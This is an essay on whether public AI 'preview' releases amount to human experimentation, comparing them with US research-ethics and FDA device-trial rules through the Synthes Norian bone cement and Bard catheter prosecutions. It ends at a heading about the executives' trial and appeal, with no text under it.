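# When public AI releases amount to experiments on users without research protections

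## Where the law draws the line between testing and selling

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) often release a system to the public before they consider it finished. They label it a "preview" or a "beta", watch how people use it, and change it in response. Some do this under a deliberate policy called iterative deployment, releasing successive models partly to learn from their use. By contrast, a company that wants to test the safety of a new drug or implant on people must run a trial. In the United States, the trial requires participants' informed consent and an independent committee's approval, and the company may not market the product until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows it.

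It can be hard to tell whether a release is a launch or a trial. Suppose a firm puts a new chatbot on the web as a "preview", and within weeks millions of people are using it for homework, letters, and advice about their marriages and medicines. The firm warns them that the system makes mistakes. It also keeps their conversations, compares one version with another, and charges a monthly fee for faster access.

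What a company calls a release does not determine whether its users are legally research subjects. US law has two tests for that. Under the Common Rule, which protects people in research that federal agencies fund or conduct, the answer depends on what the investigators want to learn. Under the FDA's test, it depends on the product and on whether someone is using it on people to find out if it is safe or works. A general-purpose chatbot from a private company usually falls outside both, for reasons that have little to do with whether anyone is experimenting.

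### Research and practice

The rules protecting research subjects are a response to past abuses. Nazi doctors experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and their trial at Nuremberg produced a code that required the voluntary consent of every subject. In the Tuskegee study, US researchers followed untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men for about forty years and withheld effective treatment long after other patients could get it. Trott describes the outrage over Tuskegee as pivotal to the rules that followed in *Informed consent is central to research ethics*.

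A law of July 1974 set up a national commission and directed it, among other things, to consider the boundary between research on people and the routine practice of medicine. The commission answered in 1979 in *The Belmont Report*, now a document of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It defined practice as interventions designed solely for the good of an individual patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. It defined research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and draw conclusions, and so to add to generalizable knowledge. Research usually has a formal protocol, with an objective and a procedure for reaching it.

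That distinction does not depend on novelty. A surgeon who tries an unproven technique on one patient, because nothing else is likely to save that patient, has left standard practice but has not started a research project. The commission said that a procedure can be "experimental", in the sense of new or untested, without being research. But it added that radically new procedures should go into formal research early, to find out whether they are safe and effective, and that any activity with an element of research should be reviewed in its entirety.

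The philosophers Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, call this a segregation model because it treats research and practice as mutually exclusive. The model suits a hospital, where a doctor aims to help either the current patient or future ones. It fits a chatbot preview badly. The firm offers a service that users want, which resembles practice, but nobody would say that it designed the service solely for their good, and it also learns from them without a protocol. In a footnote to the text that HHS publishes, the commission declined to set any policy on "social experimentation" and left the matter to a successor body. Releasing a new kind of chatbot to a whole population at once looks closer to social experimentation than to medical care or clinical research.

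The commission also said that consent requires information, comprehension and voluntariness. Subjects should be told the research's purpose, procedures, risks and expected benefits, as well as any alternative treatment, and should be able to ask questions and withdraw at any time. The commission thought that a volunteer may need to know considerably more than an ordinary patient, since the volunteer takes on risks that their own care does not call for. Users who tick a box when they open an account are given some of this information, but the tick is almost no evidence that they understood it.

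### The Common Rule

The federal definition of research follows the commission's wording closely. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". This definition is the core of the Common Rule, which fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted in 1991 and the government revised in 2017. A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator gathers and studies information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Intervention includes blood draws and any manipulation of a person's environment for research purposes. Interaction includes ordinary communication.

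Much of the chatbot preview fits this definition. A firm that logs conversations and runs A/B tests, giving different versions to randomly chosen users and comparing the results, is investigating systematically. Changing what the chatbot tells people manipulates their environment. It is less clear whether the knowledge gained is "generalizable", a term the regulation doesn't define. A firm that studies its users only to improve its next model can argue that the knowledge concerns one product and stays inside the company. That argument is much weaker if the firm publishes the results as findings about how people behave with AI.

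This matters only if the Common Rule applies to the firm. The rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, according to *To what does this policy apply?* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the Federal Register notice that published the revised rule, explains that the agencies have no statutory authority to apply it directly to all research on people in the United States. They can attach conditions to funding, so a university that takes federal research money must also accept the rule.

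Federal agencies also considered extending the Common Rule to some clinical trials without federal funding. Their 2015 proposal covered trials at US institutions that received federal support for other human research, unless the FDA already regulated the trial. About seventy comments addressed the idea, and a slim majority opposed it. Some opponents said the institutions likely to run such trials already sent them to an institutional review board (IRB), the independent committee that must approve research on people before it starts and can stop it. Others feared the extension would cover harmless activities that involve randomization, such as a hospital's quality improvement projects. Still others thought the real gap was facilities with no federal funding at all, which the proposal would not reach, and that Congress should close that gap if anyone did.

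The agencies dropped the plan. It would not have covered the chatbot firm anyway, because it excluded firms without federal research support and applied only to trials that measured health outcomes.

The worry about randomization is fair, and it also applies to software. Companies constantly run A/B tests, many of them on the colour of a button or the wording of a menu, and sending each one to a committee would overwhelm the committees. The agencies considered limiting the extension to trials with more than minimal risk, meaning more than the harm or discomfort that people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. They decided against it because somebody would have to judge which activities crossed that threshold, and the judging would burden many projects that did not. Any proposal to treat AI releases as research will face the same difficulty.

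Some states have their own rules for research that the federal rules do not cover, and the Federal Register gives Virginia as an example. But no general American law requires a private company to treat a study of its customers as research on human subjects.

### The FDA's test

The FDA starts from the product. Its rules for testing medical devices, in the eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions* (title 21, part 812), apply to clinical investigations that involve one or more people and aim to determine whether a device is safe or effective. The investigation doesn't have to seek generalizable knowledge, so the rules cover a manufacturer that only wants to know whether its own pump works and never intends to publish. They apply regardless of who funds the investigation.

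The FDA's rules on institutional review boards (21 CFR part 56) apply to any experiment that involves a "test article" and a human subject, if the company must submit its plans to the agency beforehand or intends to submit the results later. The agency's consent rules (21 CFR part 50) use the same definition.

The test applies only to listed test articles, which are drugs, biological products, medical devices, food and colour additives, electronic products, and any other article that the FDA regulates. The standards for electronic products concern radiation safety, so whether the list covers software such as a chatbot depends on whether the software counts as a medical device. That depends largely on its intended use, meaning the purpose for which a firm offers it, judged from the firm's claims and conduct as well as the label. UMass Lowell's *IRB Guidance*, which covers studies of AI tools,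 separates products for a healthy lifestyle or general wellbeing from products with a medical purpose such as diagnosis, treatment or prevention. The university also reminds its researchers that the Common Rule and the FDA's rules apply separately. A study may pose minimal risk under the Common Rule and still involve an investigational device, meaning one that is being tested on people and may not yet be sold for that use.

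### What a device trial requires

A company that tests a device on people takes on several duties. The regulations call the company the "sponsor" and the clinicians who use the device on subjects "investigators."

1. The sponsor assesses the risk. A device is a significant risk device if it has the potential for serious risk to a subject's health, safety or welfare. The regulation lists implants, life-supporting devices and devices of substantial importance in diagnosis or treatment, and then adds a catch-all for anything else that could do serious harm. A sponsor that thinks its device falls below this level must explain why to an IRB, and the IRB may disagree.

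2. If the risk is significant, the sponsor applies to the FDA for an investigational device exemption (IDE), which is permission to ship an unapproved device so that investigators can test it on people. The application contains a written protocol, an analysis of the risks and of how the sponsor will reduce them, and a report of all earlier laboratory, animal and human testing, unpublished bad results included. The FDA can refuse if the risks outweigh the expected benefits and the value of the knowledge, if the consent process is inadequate, or if the study is scientifically unsound.

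3. An IRB reviews the investigation. It can approve it, demand changes or reject it, and the study may not begin until it has approved. Its review continues while the study runs.

4. The sponsor ships the device only to qualified investigators who have signed an agreement, and they may use it only on subjects under their supervision.

5. Every subject gives informed consent. Investigators may ask beforehand whether people might be interested, but they may not request written consent until both the IRB and the FDA have approved.

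6. The sponsor labels the device as investigational, with a warning that federal law limits it to investigational use. The labelling must describe the relevant hazards and adverse effects and may not state that the device is safe or effective for the purpose under study.

7. The sponsor monitors the study. If a serious harm occurs that the plan did not foresee, it must evaluate the event immediately. If it concludes that the risk to subjects is unreasonable, it must stop the affected part of the study within five working days of that conclusion, and within fifteen of first hearing about the harm. For a significant risk device, restarting takes fresh approval from the IRB and the FDA.

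8. Everyone reports. An investigator has ten working days to tell the sponsor and the IRB about an unforeseen harm, and the sponsor has ten to send its evaluation to the FDA, the IRBs and the other investigators. Progress reports go out at least yearly and a final report follows the end of the study. If an investigator uses the device on someone without consent, that has to go in a report too, within five working days.

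During a study, a sponsor can make small developmental changes to the device and notify the FDA within five working days, but it needs approval before making a significant change to the device's design or basic principles of operation. A firm that replaces the model behind its chatbot every few months while keeping the product's name would have trouble arguing that each replacement is a small change.

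The requirements also depend on the risk. The sponsor of a device without significant risk does not have to apply to the FDA. It is treated as having an approved IDE if it gets IRB approval and consent, labels the device as investigational, monitors the study, and meets a shorter set of record-keeping and reporting requirements. A few kinds of testing are exempt from almost all the requirements, including consumer preference testing that does not assess safety or effectiveness and puts nobody at risk. The FDA may also let doctors treat seriously ill patients with an unapproved device outside a trial when no satisfactory alternative exists, but the rules on consent and IRB review still apply.

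### The bans on promotion and sale

Besides the duties above, which protect the people in the study, separate rules keep the product off the market while the study runs. Section 812.7, in the eCFR, forbids the sponsor, the investigators and anyone acting for them to promote or test market an investigational device until the FDA has approved it for commercial distribution. Test marketing means selling or promoting a product on a small scale to see how it does. The same people may not claim that the device is safe or effective for the purpose under investigation. They may charge for it, but only enough to recover the costs of manufacture, research, development and handling. A sponsor that plans to charge must tell the FDA the price and explain why the sale is not commercialization.

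The rule for drugs is section 312.7, which FindLaw's *Promotion of investigational drugs* reproduces. It too forbids promotion, commercial distribution, test marketing and promotional claims that the drug is safe or effective for the use under study. The paragraph that once dealt with charging is now empty, and the FDA regulates the price of trial drugs elsewhere.

Both sections also forbid sponsors to drag a study out. A device sponsor must stop promptly once the data show that the device cannot win approval, and a drug sponsor must not carry on once the results look sufficient to support an application to sell. Sponsors are therefore not free to decide how long a product stays in testing. No comparable rule limits how long a software firm may label a product "beta".

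The bans allow some communication about products under investigation. Section 312.7 expressly protects the full exchange of scientific information about a drug, in both journals and the lay press. Device makers may also announce that a product is available for investigation and advertise for subjects, and the FDA's *Preparing Notices of Availability of Investigational Medical Devices* (1999) explains how to do so without violating section 812.7.

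The law forbids selling even when the subjects have consented and a committee has approved, partly because selling undermines consent. Someone who has seen the advertisement reads the consent form already believing that the product works. Also, a firm that can earn full price from an untested product has little reason to finish the test and some reason to avoid learning the result. The chatbot firm in the example advertises its preview and charges for it. If its product were an investigational device, the warning that the system makes mistakes would fit the labelling rules, but nearly everything else about the release would violate section 812.7.

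### Why most consumer AI falls outside

The chatbot falls outside the Common Rule because of who funds it, and outside the FDA's rules because of the kind of product it is. No official reviews the release to decide whether it is safe or whether it is an experiment.

A university researcher with a federal grant who gave a chatbot to fifty students to study how it affected them would normally have to submit the study to an institutional review board (IRB). UMass Lowell lists concerns such a board might have even when the product is not a medical device: privacy, bias, false statements by the system, users who rely on it too much, distress, how emergencies are handled, and updates to the model during the study. A firm that releases the same chatbot to millions of people has the same concerns to consider, but no one outside the firm is entitled to ask about them before the release.

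There are reasonable arguments for leaving the law as it is. Most software does little harm, users can generally stop using it, and advance review would delay many harmless products and add to their cost in order to catch a few dangerous ones. The Belmont commission itself refused to call something research merely because it was new. These arguments are weaker when the possible harm is serious and nobody yet knows how likely it is, the situation the FDA's rules were designed for. They are weaker still when a firm releases a product partly to find out. The people who bear the risk are then producing knowledge for the benefit of others, as research subjects do, often without having been told. The European Union has partly adopted this view through a consent rule for testing certain AI systems on people before those systems go on sale.

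### Five questions

The legal categories depend on funding and product type, so they are a poor guide to what a release did to people. Five questions drawn from the substance of the rules are a better guide, and they apply to medical devices as well as chatbots. The questions about risk and purpose help show whether a release was an experiment, and those about selling, consent and outside control help show whether the people in it had any protection.

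1. Was the risk of this use unknown? The use matters as much as the product, since a device that is safe for one purpose may be untested for another.

2. Did the firm use the release to find out? Its stated reasons count as evidence here, and so does its conduct, such as what it recorded, which versions it compared and what it changed afterwards. Every seller learns something from its customers, so the answer will often be a matter of degree.

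3. Did the firm promote or sell the product meanwhile? Under the FDA's rules a sponsor may recover its costs but may not advertise, test market or claim success in advance.

4. Did people know, and could they refuse? Knowing means more than having had access to the terms of service. Refusing has to be a real option, which it may not be for somebody whose employer or school has adopted the product, or for a bystander who never chose to use it.

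5. Could an outsider review or stop it? In a device trial both the IRB and the FDA can do so, before the first subject and at any point afterwards. A safety team inside the company may be competent and sincere, but it answers to the people who want the release to go ahead.

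## The Norian bone cement "test market"

In 2009 federal prosecutors in Philadelphia accused Synthes, a maker of plates and screws for broken bones, of running clinical trials that the company called a "test market". Between 2002 and 2004 Synthes taught surgeons to inject a bone cement into the spine to treat a type of fracture, though the FDA had not allowed it to sell the cement for that use, and it collected details of the operations. Several patients died during surgery.

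The companies and four executives pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed the evidence, and much of the public account comes from the prosecution. But prosecutors drew heavily on Synthes's own minutes and emails, and the judge who sentenced the executives agreed with them on the main points.

### The decision against a trial

Synthes bought Norian, a young Californian company, in 1999 for about $50 million, according to a 2012 Fortune investigation. Norian made a calcium phosphate cement that fills cracks in bone and slowly turns into bone. The FDA already allowed it to sell one version for the arm and another for the skull, but Synthes was more interested in the spine. In the United States, osteoporosis causes an estimated 700,000 vertebral compression fractures a year, in which a weakened bone of the spine collapses. Some surgeons treated these fractures with vertebroplasty, injecting cement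 through a needle into the broken vertebra, and nearly all used an acrylic cement.

A device maker can enter the US market by obtaining clearance, which requires showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, or by obtaining premarket approval, which is usually slower and more expensive. An FDA representative told Synthes that using the cement in the spine would "almost definitely" require a path that typically involves clinical trials. Because the cement could do serious harm, Synthes would need an investigational device exemption (IDE) before starting a trial.

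Synthes started with market research, interviewing spine surgeons about the cement in 2000. Michael Sharp, of the regulatory department, learned by chance that colleagues were planning a test market. He warned them that even suggesting the cement for vertebroplasty would count as promoting an unapproved use. Richard Bohner, the vice president then in charge of regulatory affairs, passed the warning on to Michael Huggins, the head of Synthes North America, telling him, "We have no indication for this, as you know!" The exchange appears in the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Richard E. Bohner v. The Inspector General* (2014), a ruling on whether the government could bar Bohner from federal health programmes.

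In late 2001 Thomas Higgins, president of the spine division, asked a regulatory employee to outline a proper trial. The estimate was 36 months and at least $1 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Guilty Plea Memorandum*. That November, Higgins, Huggins and other managers discussed it with the chief executive, Hansjörg Wyss. The minutes record a decision "not to pursue an IDE study" and to have a few sites perform 60 to 80 procedures and publish the results. Nisra Thongpreda, then the product manager, told a grand jury that Wyss had rejected the trial. Prosecutors also attributed the decision to Wyss but never charged him. He declined to discuss it with Fortune.

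Publication was central to the plan. Synthes could not legally advertise the cement for these fractures, but papers by respected surgeons might persuade other surgeons to use it. A planned series of operations whose results were intended for publication is close to what the Belmont commission meant by research, although Synthes had no protocol for it.

### The warnings

The first bad signs came before that meeting. In February 2001 a surgeon who had treated about 50 of these fractures with acrylic cement, without incident, used a Norian cement on two patients. Both patients' blood pressure fell sharply, and one spent three or four days in intensive care. Synthes called in surgeons and researchers to find out why. Sohail Mirza, a surgeon at the University of Washington, suggested that the cement might react with blood before it hardened, and said that Synthes must study this before anyone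 used it on more patients. The company paid for a small study.

The results came in the spring of 2002. In test tubes of human blood, a small amount of cement produced a very large clot. The researchers then injected the cement into a pig. They had expected to kill the animal slowly with 10 cubic centimetres, but its heart and lungs failed after two, and clots filled the arteries of its lungs. The researchers concluded that the calcium in the cement gave clots a surface to form on and triggered clotting chemically. Cement can leak from a vertebra into the many blood vessels around the spine and travel from there to the lungs.

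A pilot study this small could not establish how often the cement would harm people, but it gave reason to find out before using the cement on more of them. An application for an investigational device exemption (IDE) would have shown the FDA what happened to the pig.

The plainest warning came from Ken Lambert, a surgeon who had advised Synthes for decades. He found a box of the cement in the company's offices, addressed to a spine surgeon, with mixing instructions inside. He called Huggins, who wrote to colleagues on 30 May 2002 that he was having second thoughts. On 10 June Lambert wrote to Huggins and Higgins that giving surgeons the cement without a protocol "amounts to human experimentation", and that the only defence seemed to be that the study would be small. He sent the message to Wyss the next day. The project went ahead, and Fortune found no explanation in the record for why Huggins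 let the matter drop.

### Selling and testing at the same time

The first phase began in late summer 2002 with an older version, Norian SRS. The label said not to mix it with anything. Synthes taught surgeons to mix it with barium sulfate, which makes the cement easier to see on X-rays, and to inject it into fractured vertebrae.

That December the FDA cleared a ready-made version, Norian XR. The FDA's *510(k) Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* (2002) limits it to gaps in bone "not intrinsic to the stability of the bony structure", which rules out a collapsed vertebra that has to bear weight. The agency also required the label to warn that the cement was not for treating vertebral compression fractures. Synthes had already promised the FDA in May that it would not promote the product for vertebroplasty. In February 2003 an employee asked whether the company could promote it for that use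 if surgeons also fitted screws. The agency said no, because that would be a new intended use and would need premarket approval and clinical data.

By then one patient, Lois Eskind, aged 70, had died. Her blood pressure dropped suddenly during surgery with the mixed cement in January 2003, and she did not recover. Her surgeon could not rule the cement out as a cause. Manufacturers must report to the FDA within 30 days any death to which their device may have contributed, but Synthes did not report Eskind's death.

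In July 2003 managers met to decide whether Norian XR was safe enough to sell. They knew of three bad events in about 34 operations. They considered continuing, postponing, or cancelling the project as "too unsafe", and chose to continue at more sites. According to the minutes, more cases would help them estimate the risk and "decide what level is too high". This is the best evidence that the test market was a safety study, because the company's own managers described it as one. The people who would make that decision also had money at stake. Five months earlier Bohner had signed a marketing plan that forecast after-tax profits of 35 times the cost of the raw materials.

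The company then trained surgeons in groups, paying their travel costs and letting them practise on cadavers. Between August 2003 and mid-January 2004 it trained about 52 surgeons to use Norian XR on the fractures named in the warning, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *International Medical Device Maker Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2010). Before reordering cement, sales staff had to fill in a form about each operation, including the age of the fracture and how far the bone had collapsed. At the first training session Synthes did not mention the death, the earlier emergencies or the pilot studies. Pharmaceutical Processing World reports about 200 spine operations.

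In September 2003 Ryoichi Kikuchi, an 83-year-old physicist, died during surgery with Norian XR. His surgeon blamed a cement leak and complained that the sales consultant had pushed the product on him. A second training session went ahead that day and the next. Joe Lane, another surgeon in the test market, told Synthes that since it was collecting information on patients, it should have gone to the institutional review board (IRB) of every participating hospital. In November employees drafted a proposal to seek an IDE after all, partly because competitors were using the label's warning to win customers. Synthes never showed the proposal to the FDA, and at the end of December it began limited sales beyond the test market.

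Barbara Marcelino, aged 83, died in January 2004, minutes after her surgeon injected the cement. Synthes cancelled further training but did not recall the product. A recall would have required it to give the FDA details of all three deaths. The company sent surgeons a letter that mentioned deaths but left out the test market and the clotting studies. When an FDA investigator arrived unannounced that May, several employees gave false accounts, and Bohner denied that a test market had existed.

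Prosecutors count three deaths, while Fortune counts at least five, apparently adding one patient who died in 2007 and another in 2009, well after the test market ended. It is less certain whether the cement killed any of them. Bohner argued that the three patients in the prosecutors' count were old and ill and probably died of their existing conditions. The autopsy on Marcelino found foreign material in the blood vessels of her lungs, but long attempts at resuscitation made the results inconclusive, and nobody performed autopsies on the other two. Carolyn Cozad Hughes, the administrative law judge in Bohner's appeal, answered that Synthes could have investigated the deaths and should not benefit from having failed to do so. She was right about responsibility, but that does not settle whether the cement caused the deaths.

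### Charges and sentences

In June 2009 a grand jury indicted Norian, by then a Synthes subsidiary, on 52 felony counts and Synthes on 44 misdemeanour counts. Huggins, Higgins, Bohner and John Walsh, who had become the spine division's regulatory director in August 2003, faced one misdemeanour count each, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *International Medical Device Maker and Four Executives Charged* (2009).

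In October 2010 both companies agreed to plead guilty to a reduced set of charges. Norian admitted one felony, conspiracy to obstruct the FDA and commit other offences, and 110 misdemeanours, and agreed to pay a $22.5 million fine. Synthes admitted one misdemeanour and agreed to pay $669,800 in fines and forfeiture. A further $138,000 settled civil claims that the operations had led to improper billing of federal health programmes. Synthes also had to sell Norian's assets and accept five years of supervised compliance. Norian's fine was more than twenty times the low estimate of what the avoided clinical trial would have cost. But Synthes sold the cement business for $22 million, and Johnson & Johnson later bought Synthes for nearly $20 billion, so the penalty probably did not hurt the owners much.

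In November 2011 Judge Legrome Davis sentenced the executives Huggins and Higgins to nine months in prison and Walsh to five, and fined each of them $100,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executives of International Medical Device Maker Sentenced to Prison* (2011). Bohner received eight months and the same fine that December. The sentencing guidelines had suggested six months at most.

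### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

All four men were convicted under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which lets a court convict an executive without proof that he took part in the offence or knew about it. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it a misdemeanour to ship an adulterated or misbranded product, whatever the shipper intended. Once prosecutors have proved that the company did so, they need to show only that the executive's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. The maximum sentence is a year in prison.

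The leading case, *United States v. Park*, concerned conditions in a company's warehouse. Chief Justice Burger (1975) held that a jury could convict if the defendant had a "responsible relation" to the situation and the authority to deal with it. The defendant argued that he had relied on subordinates to handle sanitation, and Burger allowed prosecutors to respond with evidence of an earlier FDA warning.

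Government lawyers defend the responsible corporate officer doctrine as a deterrent, since companies can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Defence lawyers object to sending people to prison for what others did. In *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine*, Bentivoglio, Bragg and colleagues (2018) called for legal protections even though they thought prosecutors had used the doctrine cautiously.

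The Synthes sentences are a poor test of that objection. Judge Davis said that this was not a case under the doctrine "in the traditional sense", because the men before him had repeatedly made the decisions themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge reaffirms 9-month sentence of Synthes executive* (2011) quotes his finding that Higgins had "personally participated" in the scheme. The doctrine made the convictions easier to obtain, but evidence that the men knew what was happening explains the length of their sentences. An executive who knew nothing could expect more leniency, though perhaps not immunity. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld jail terms for two food executives who had pleaded guilty under the doctrine, as FDLI's *Top Food and Drug Cases, 2016* (2017) reports.

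Prosecutors may now bring fewer cases without proof of intent. A May 2025 executive order generally disfavours prosecuting regulatory offences this way, and Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, suggested that the FDA might have to justify such cases or move towards proving intent. Prosecutors still pursue individuals who hide harm. According to Cooley's *DOJ Targets Failure to Report Adverse Events* (2026), the former chief regulatory officer of ExThera, which makes an experimental blood filter, pleaded guilty to failing to report adverse events after two cancer patients died. Prosecutors alleged that the officer had deliberately concealed the deaths to protect a $10 million deal.

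### What made it an experiment

The prosecutors said that Synthes had seen two ways forward. It could legally tell the FDA what the cement was for, obtain an IDE and run a trial, or it could illegally promote the cement through a test market and judge the results "according to its own standards". They argued that by choosing the test market, Synthes deprived patients of the safeguards of a supervised trial. An IRB would have learned of the deaths promptly and could have stopped the study. Patients went into surgery without knowing about the clots or the earlier emergencies, so they could not refuse on those grounds.

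Doctors may legally use a device in ways that the FDA has not approved, but the manufacturer may not promote those uses. Higgins's lawyer called this a "disconnect", and the defence had a serious point. If surgeons had been choosing Norian cement on their own, Synthes would have been observing medical practice. But hardly anyone in the United States used the cement for these fractures before Synthes's campaign, so the company created the practice that it then measured.

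Prosecutors also objected to the term "test market." They noted that a test market is ordinarily a limited release of a product to learn what customers prefer among its approved uses. Synthes, however, was asking whether an unapproved use was safe. A similar argument about preference testing arose over the Bard heart catheters. According to Medtech Insight's *Synthes Bone Void Filler Off-Label Concerns, MDR Gaps Elicit FDA Warning*, the FDA told Synthes that it should have obtained an investigational device exemption (IDE) before asking doctors about patients' experiences.

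Before Synthes began its test market, the FDA had ruled out, in writing, one specific use of the cement, and the company had seen a pig die. The case should therefore not be read as a general ban on learning from customers. Few software releases involve a written prohibition or a warning like the pig's death. A firm that releases a general-purpose product without knowing of any particular danger has done something different, and the severity of the Synthes sentences is little guide to how a court would treat it.

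The executives' crime was shipping an adulterated device. None of the charges was for experimenting on people without their consent. The law treats a device as adulterated if it needs an IDE and lacks one, so a company whose product is outside the FDA's authority could follow the same plan without committing that crime.

Hughes held that promoting unauthorized experiments on people, particularly without their informed consent, had a significant adverse effect on them even if nothing else went wrong. Her reasoning would apply to other products, but she was deciding only how long to exclude one executive from federal health programmes.

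## The Bard heart catheters and the exception for preference testing

Synthes had no permission to sell its Norian cement for the spine. C.R. Bard, another device company, already had an approved heart catheter when it got into trouble with the FDA in the late 1980s. It had redesigned the catheter and tried the new version on patients before the agency had approved the change. Software firms do something similar when they send an update to some of their users, so the Bard case is more relevant than the Norian one to deciding when gathering feedback becomes a safety test. US device law has an exception for testing customer preferences, and Bard's executives relied on it at their trial.

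### The one-turn limit

In angioplasty, a doctor threads a thin wire with a small balloon near its tip through an artery in the leg or groin to a blocked artery of the heart. The doctor inflates the balloon to press the blockage against the artery wall, then deflates and removes it. The balloon catheters used in this procedure belong to Class III, the FDA's most heavily regulated class of devices. A manufacturer needs premarket approval to sell one and must file an application, called a supplement, before making any change that affects its safety or effectiveness.

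Bard's catheter division, United States Catheter and Instrument (USCI), had the whole American market in the early 1980s but lost about half of it by the end of the decade. Most of what is known about its conduct comes from *United States v. Prigmore* (Stahl, 2001), the appeals court's opinion on the executives' convictions. In 1987 USCI introduced Probe A, which sold very well at first. The label told doctors not to rotate it more than one full turn in the same direction, but doctors sometimes thought they had to. When they turned it further, the balloon tended to wrap around the wire and would not deflate, which blocked the artery and made the catheter hard to remove.

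USCI's solution was Probe B, which attached the balloon to a plastic tube threaded over the wire. A doctor could then turn the wire more than once without tangling the balloon.

### "Disaster checking"

In late October 1988 USCI began shipping Probe B without an investigational device exemption (IDE) to find out how it performed in patients. Sales representatives gathered doctors' reactions and passed them to headquarters. The company called this "disaster checking". Judging from its documents, it wanted to know how well the catheter turned and steered and how it compared with Probe A.

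On 11 November USCI asked the FDA to approve the redesign and said it did not need testing in humans. The agency asked for proof. In mid-December USCI replied that laboratory "bench" tests had established the catheter's safety and effectiveness, and that the FDA could also rely on the Probe A data because the two devices were similar. Lee Leichter, USCI's head of regulatory affairs, wrote "Excellent work" on the paperwork. The FDA approved Probe B on 19 January 1989. USCI had not told the agency that doctors were already using the catheter in patients, or that the wire broke in those patients many times more often than Probe A's did in ordinary use.

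Many reports of broken wires came in once Probe B was on sale. According to evidence at the trial, its wire broke 25 times as often as Probe A's, and was far more likely to break when a doctor had turned it more than once in the same direction. The breaks also did more harm. When a Probe A wire broke, the metal tip usually came out with the rest of the catheter, but Probe B's tip often stayed behind, and the doctor had to leave it in the patient or remove it by invasive surgery. USCI's president, John Cvinar, had appointed a "Crisis Team" to deal with the problem. Some of its members urged a recall, but USCI and Bard refused.

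Probe B still carried the one-turn warning, but USCI's sales staff promoted it as the solution to Probe A's twisting problem. One representative told a doctor that ten turns were fine. Another told several doctors at a conference that they could use up to 15 turns, and was reprimanded for it.

USCI then tried to fix the breaks with Probe C. It bench tested eight prototypes and shipped two or three of them for use in patients, again without an IDE, to see whether the tip held better. Some did worse than Probe B. The company chose a version with a 30 percent thicker core wire and sold it without filing a supplement. The label was essentially the old one, with an inconspicuous dot or small "C" that only USCI would recognise.

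The FDA found out about Probe C in the spring of 1989 and asked for an explanation. In a letter of 15 May, USCI wrote that its changes had "substantially reduced the risk of critical tip failure" but had not affected safety. It argued that a change affects safety only if it matters when doctors follow the label, and that Probe B broke only when they ignored it. USCI also compared Probe B's breakage with the rate in Probe A's original clinical testing, leaving out Probe A's much lower rate in ordinary use. On 9 June the FDA ordered a recall of both catheters.

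### Preference or safety

The exception, in paragraph (c)(4) of eCFR's *§ 812.2 Applicability*, covers consumer preference testing, testing of a modification, and testing of a combination of devices already on the market. It applies only if the testing is not "for the purpose of determining safety or effectiveness" and also does not put subjects at risk. An exempt study needs no application to the FDA, so the company itself initially judges whether the study qualifies.

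The executives said that disaster checking met both conditions. They said they had wanted to know whether doctors liked the new catheter, which in their view exposed patients to no risks beyond those of Probe A. They also said that they had not been determining "safety" or "effectiveness" as they understood those words in the regulations. On appeal they hinted at a broader argument, that the testing rules concern only the formal scientific evidence the FDA bases its approvals on, and that the sales representatives had only been collecting informal feedback. The court declined to consider this because the defence had not developed it at trial.

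Prosecutors answered that a company is testing safety or effectiveness when it asks how far a catheter can turn inside a patient and how its performance compares with that of the old one. USCI's own paperwork supported this argument. When the company finally filed a supplement for Probe C in August 1989, it said that it had distributed the catheter since March "to determine the safety and efficacy of the device", although it had been selling Probe C for part of that time. By August it needed human data, so it may have described earlier sales as a study. But it could hardly treat the feedback as a matter of preference while it was shipping the catheter and as safety evidence once the FDA had objected.

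A second line of catheters, the Miniprofile, offers even clearer evidence of purpose. Some of its balloons were slow to deflate, so USCI reduced the number of tiny tubes that fill and empty the balloon from three to two and tried the new version on patients. An internal document listed one objective as verifying that "non-deflation of the balloon will not occur". Cvinar called the changeover a "safety issue" in a memo. Leichter did not want the new label to show the number of tubes because "we don't want it to be evident to the FDA".

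I find it difficult to see these trials as preference tests.

The aim was to learn whether a balloon would deflate inside a living heart, which has little to do with whether a doctor likes the product.

### The company's plea

Bard pleaded guilty to 391 felonies, including one count of conspiracy, 17 of mail fraud, eight of making false statements to the FDA and 363 of shipping adulterated devices. Of the shipping counts, 98 were for sending out devices for human testing that the agency had not approved. Bard agreed to pay $61 million, half as a criminal fine and half as a civil settlement. Wolf (1994) noted in the sentencing opinion, *United States v. CR Bard, Inc*, that the total equalled the government's estimate of gross sales from the illegal activity, and that the fine was more than three times the next highest in any FDA case.

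Catheter tips had broken off inside 50 patients, and at least 17 patients had coronary bypass surgery after a Probe B tip break. Two other patients died during or shortly after procedures with a Miniprofile catheter. Wolf made no finding on whether Bard's crimes caused any of these deaths or injuries. He thought it was enough that a company could foresee such consequences. He wrote that doctors had to rely on the FDA and the company for information, and patients had to rely on their doctors, so withholding information from the FDA deprived all of them of it.

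He also quoted a Bard engineer's memo complaining that the company had begun production with known design flaws, planning to "fix these things on the way". Wolf found it disturbing that nobody had gone public. Employees who raised doubts had faced implicit threats to their jobs.

### The executives' trial and appeal

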